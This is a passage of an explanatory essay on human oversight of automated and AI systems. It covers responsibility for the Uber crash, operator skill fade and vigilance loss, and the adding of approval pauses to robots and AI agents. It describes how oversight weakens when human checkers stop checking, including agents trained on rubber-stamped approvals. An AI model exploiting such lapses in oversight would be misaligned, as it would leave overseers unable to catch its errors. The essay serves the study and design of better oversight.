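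Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of who should be held responsible is compatible with these cases. The decisions that made the Uber car dangerous can be traced to particular people, even though the courts punished someone else, which fits Elish's account of who tends to be held responsible. A company that wants to claim control through design could name, before an accident, the people responsible for each operating limit.

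### Drifting out of the loop

The other complaint about nominal overseers is that they stop overseeing. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures.

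Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors' skills had faded at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But it measured skill on real patients within months of the change, whereas most evidence on fading skills comes from simulators.

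Mitchell and colleagues, who reviewed such work for AI agents, argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can see what is happening independently of the machine. They also raise the possibility of a feedback loop in which developers train the next system on approvals from users who were not really checking. Their evidence comes mostly from office work and programming, but the simulator experiments on vigilance and the Uber driver's behaviour provide similar evidence for physical systems.

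Drift is a serious problem for oversight that depends on catching individual errors. It does less damage to decisions made before the system is used, because people can make those when they are rested and have the evidence in front of them. But people who set limits can drift too. An engineer signing off the hundredth software update may be as careless as an operator who has approved alarms all day.

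### Slowing the machine down

Some people would keep human approval or close supervision and slow the machine enough for a person to keep up. Factories have done this for decades. When a worker programs an industrial robot from inside its safety fence, international standards limit the arm to 250 millimetres per second. If the worker takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the arm travels about 38 centimetres at that speed, compared with three metres at a working speed of two metres per second.

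Software can have similar pauses, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for AI agents. CISA suggests that an AI system that rewrites a plant's control logic should have points where a person must intervene. Experiments give this some support. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. They also liked those designs least, so a company that competes on convenience has a reason to remove them.

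A system can be slowed down only if its operator controls the pace of the task. The robot arm moves fast only because its owner wants more output, so its owner can slow it. A delivery vehicle can approach a crowded pavement at walking speed, and a power company can let software propose new relay settings overnight for an engineer to approve in the morning. But a machine that responds to lightning, a fibrillating heart or an incoming missile has to act within the time the event allows, and slowing it would defeat its purpose.

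Many machines take some actions that are too urgent for a person to approve and others that could wait for approval. The Cruise car had to brake immediately, but it could have waited for a person's approval before it pulled over.
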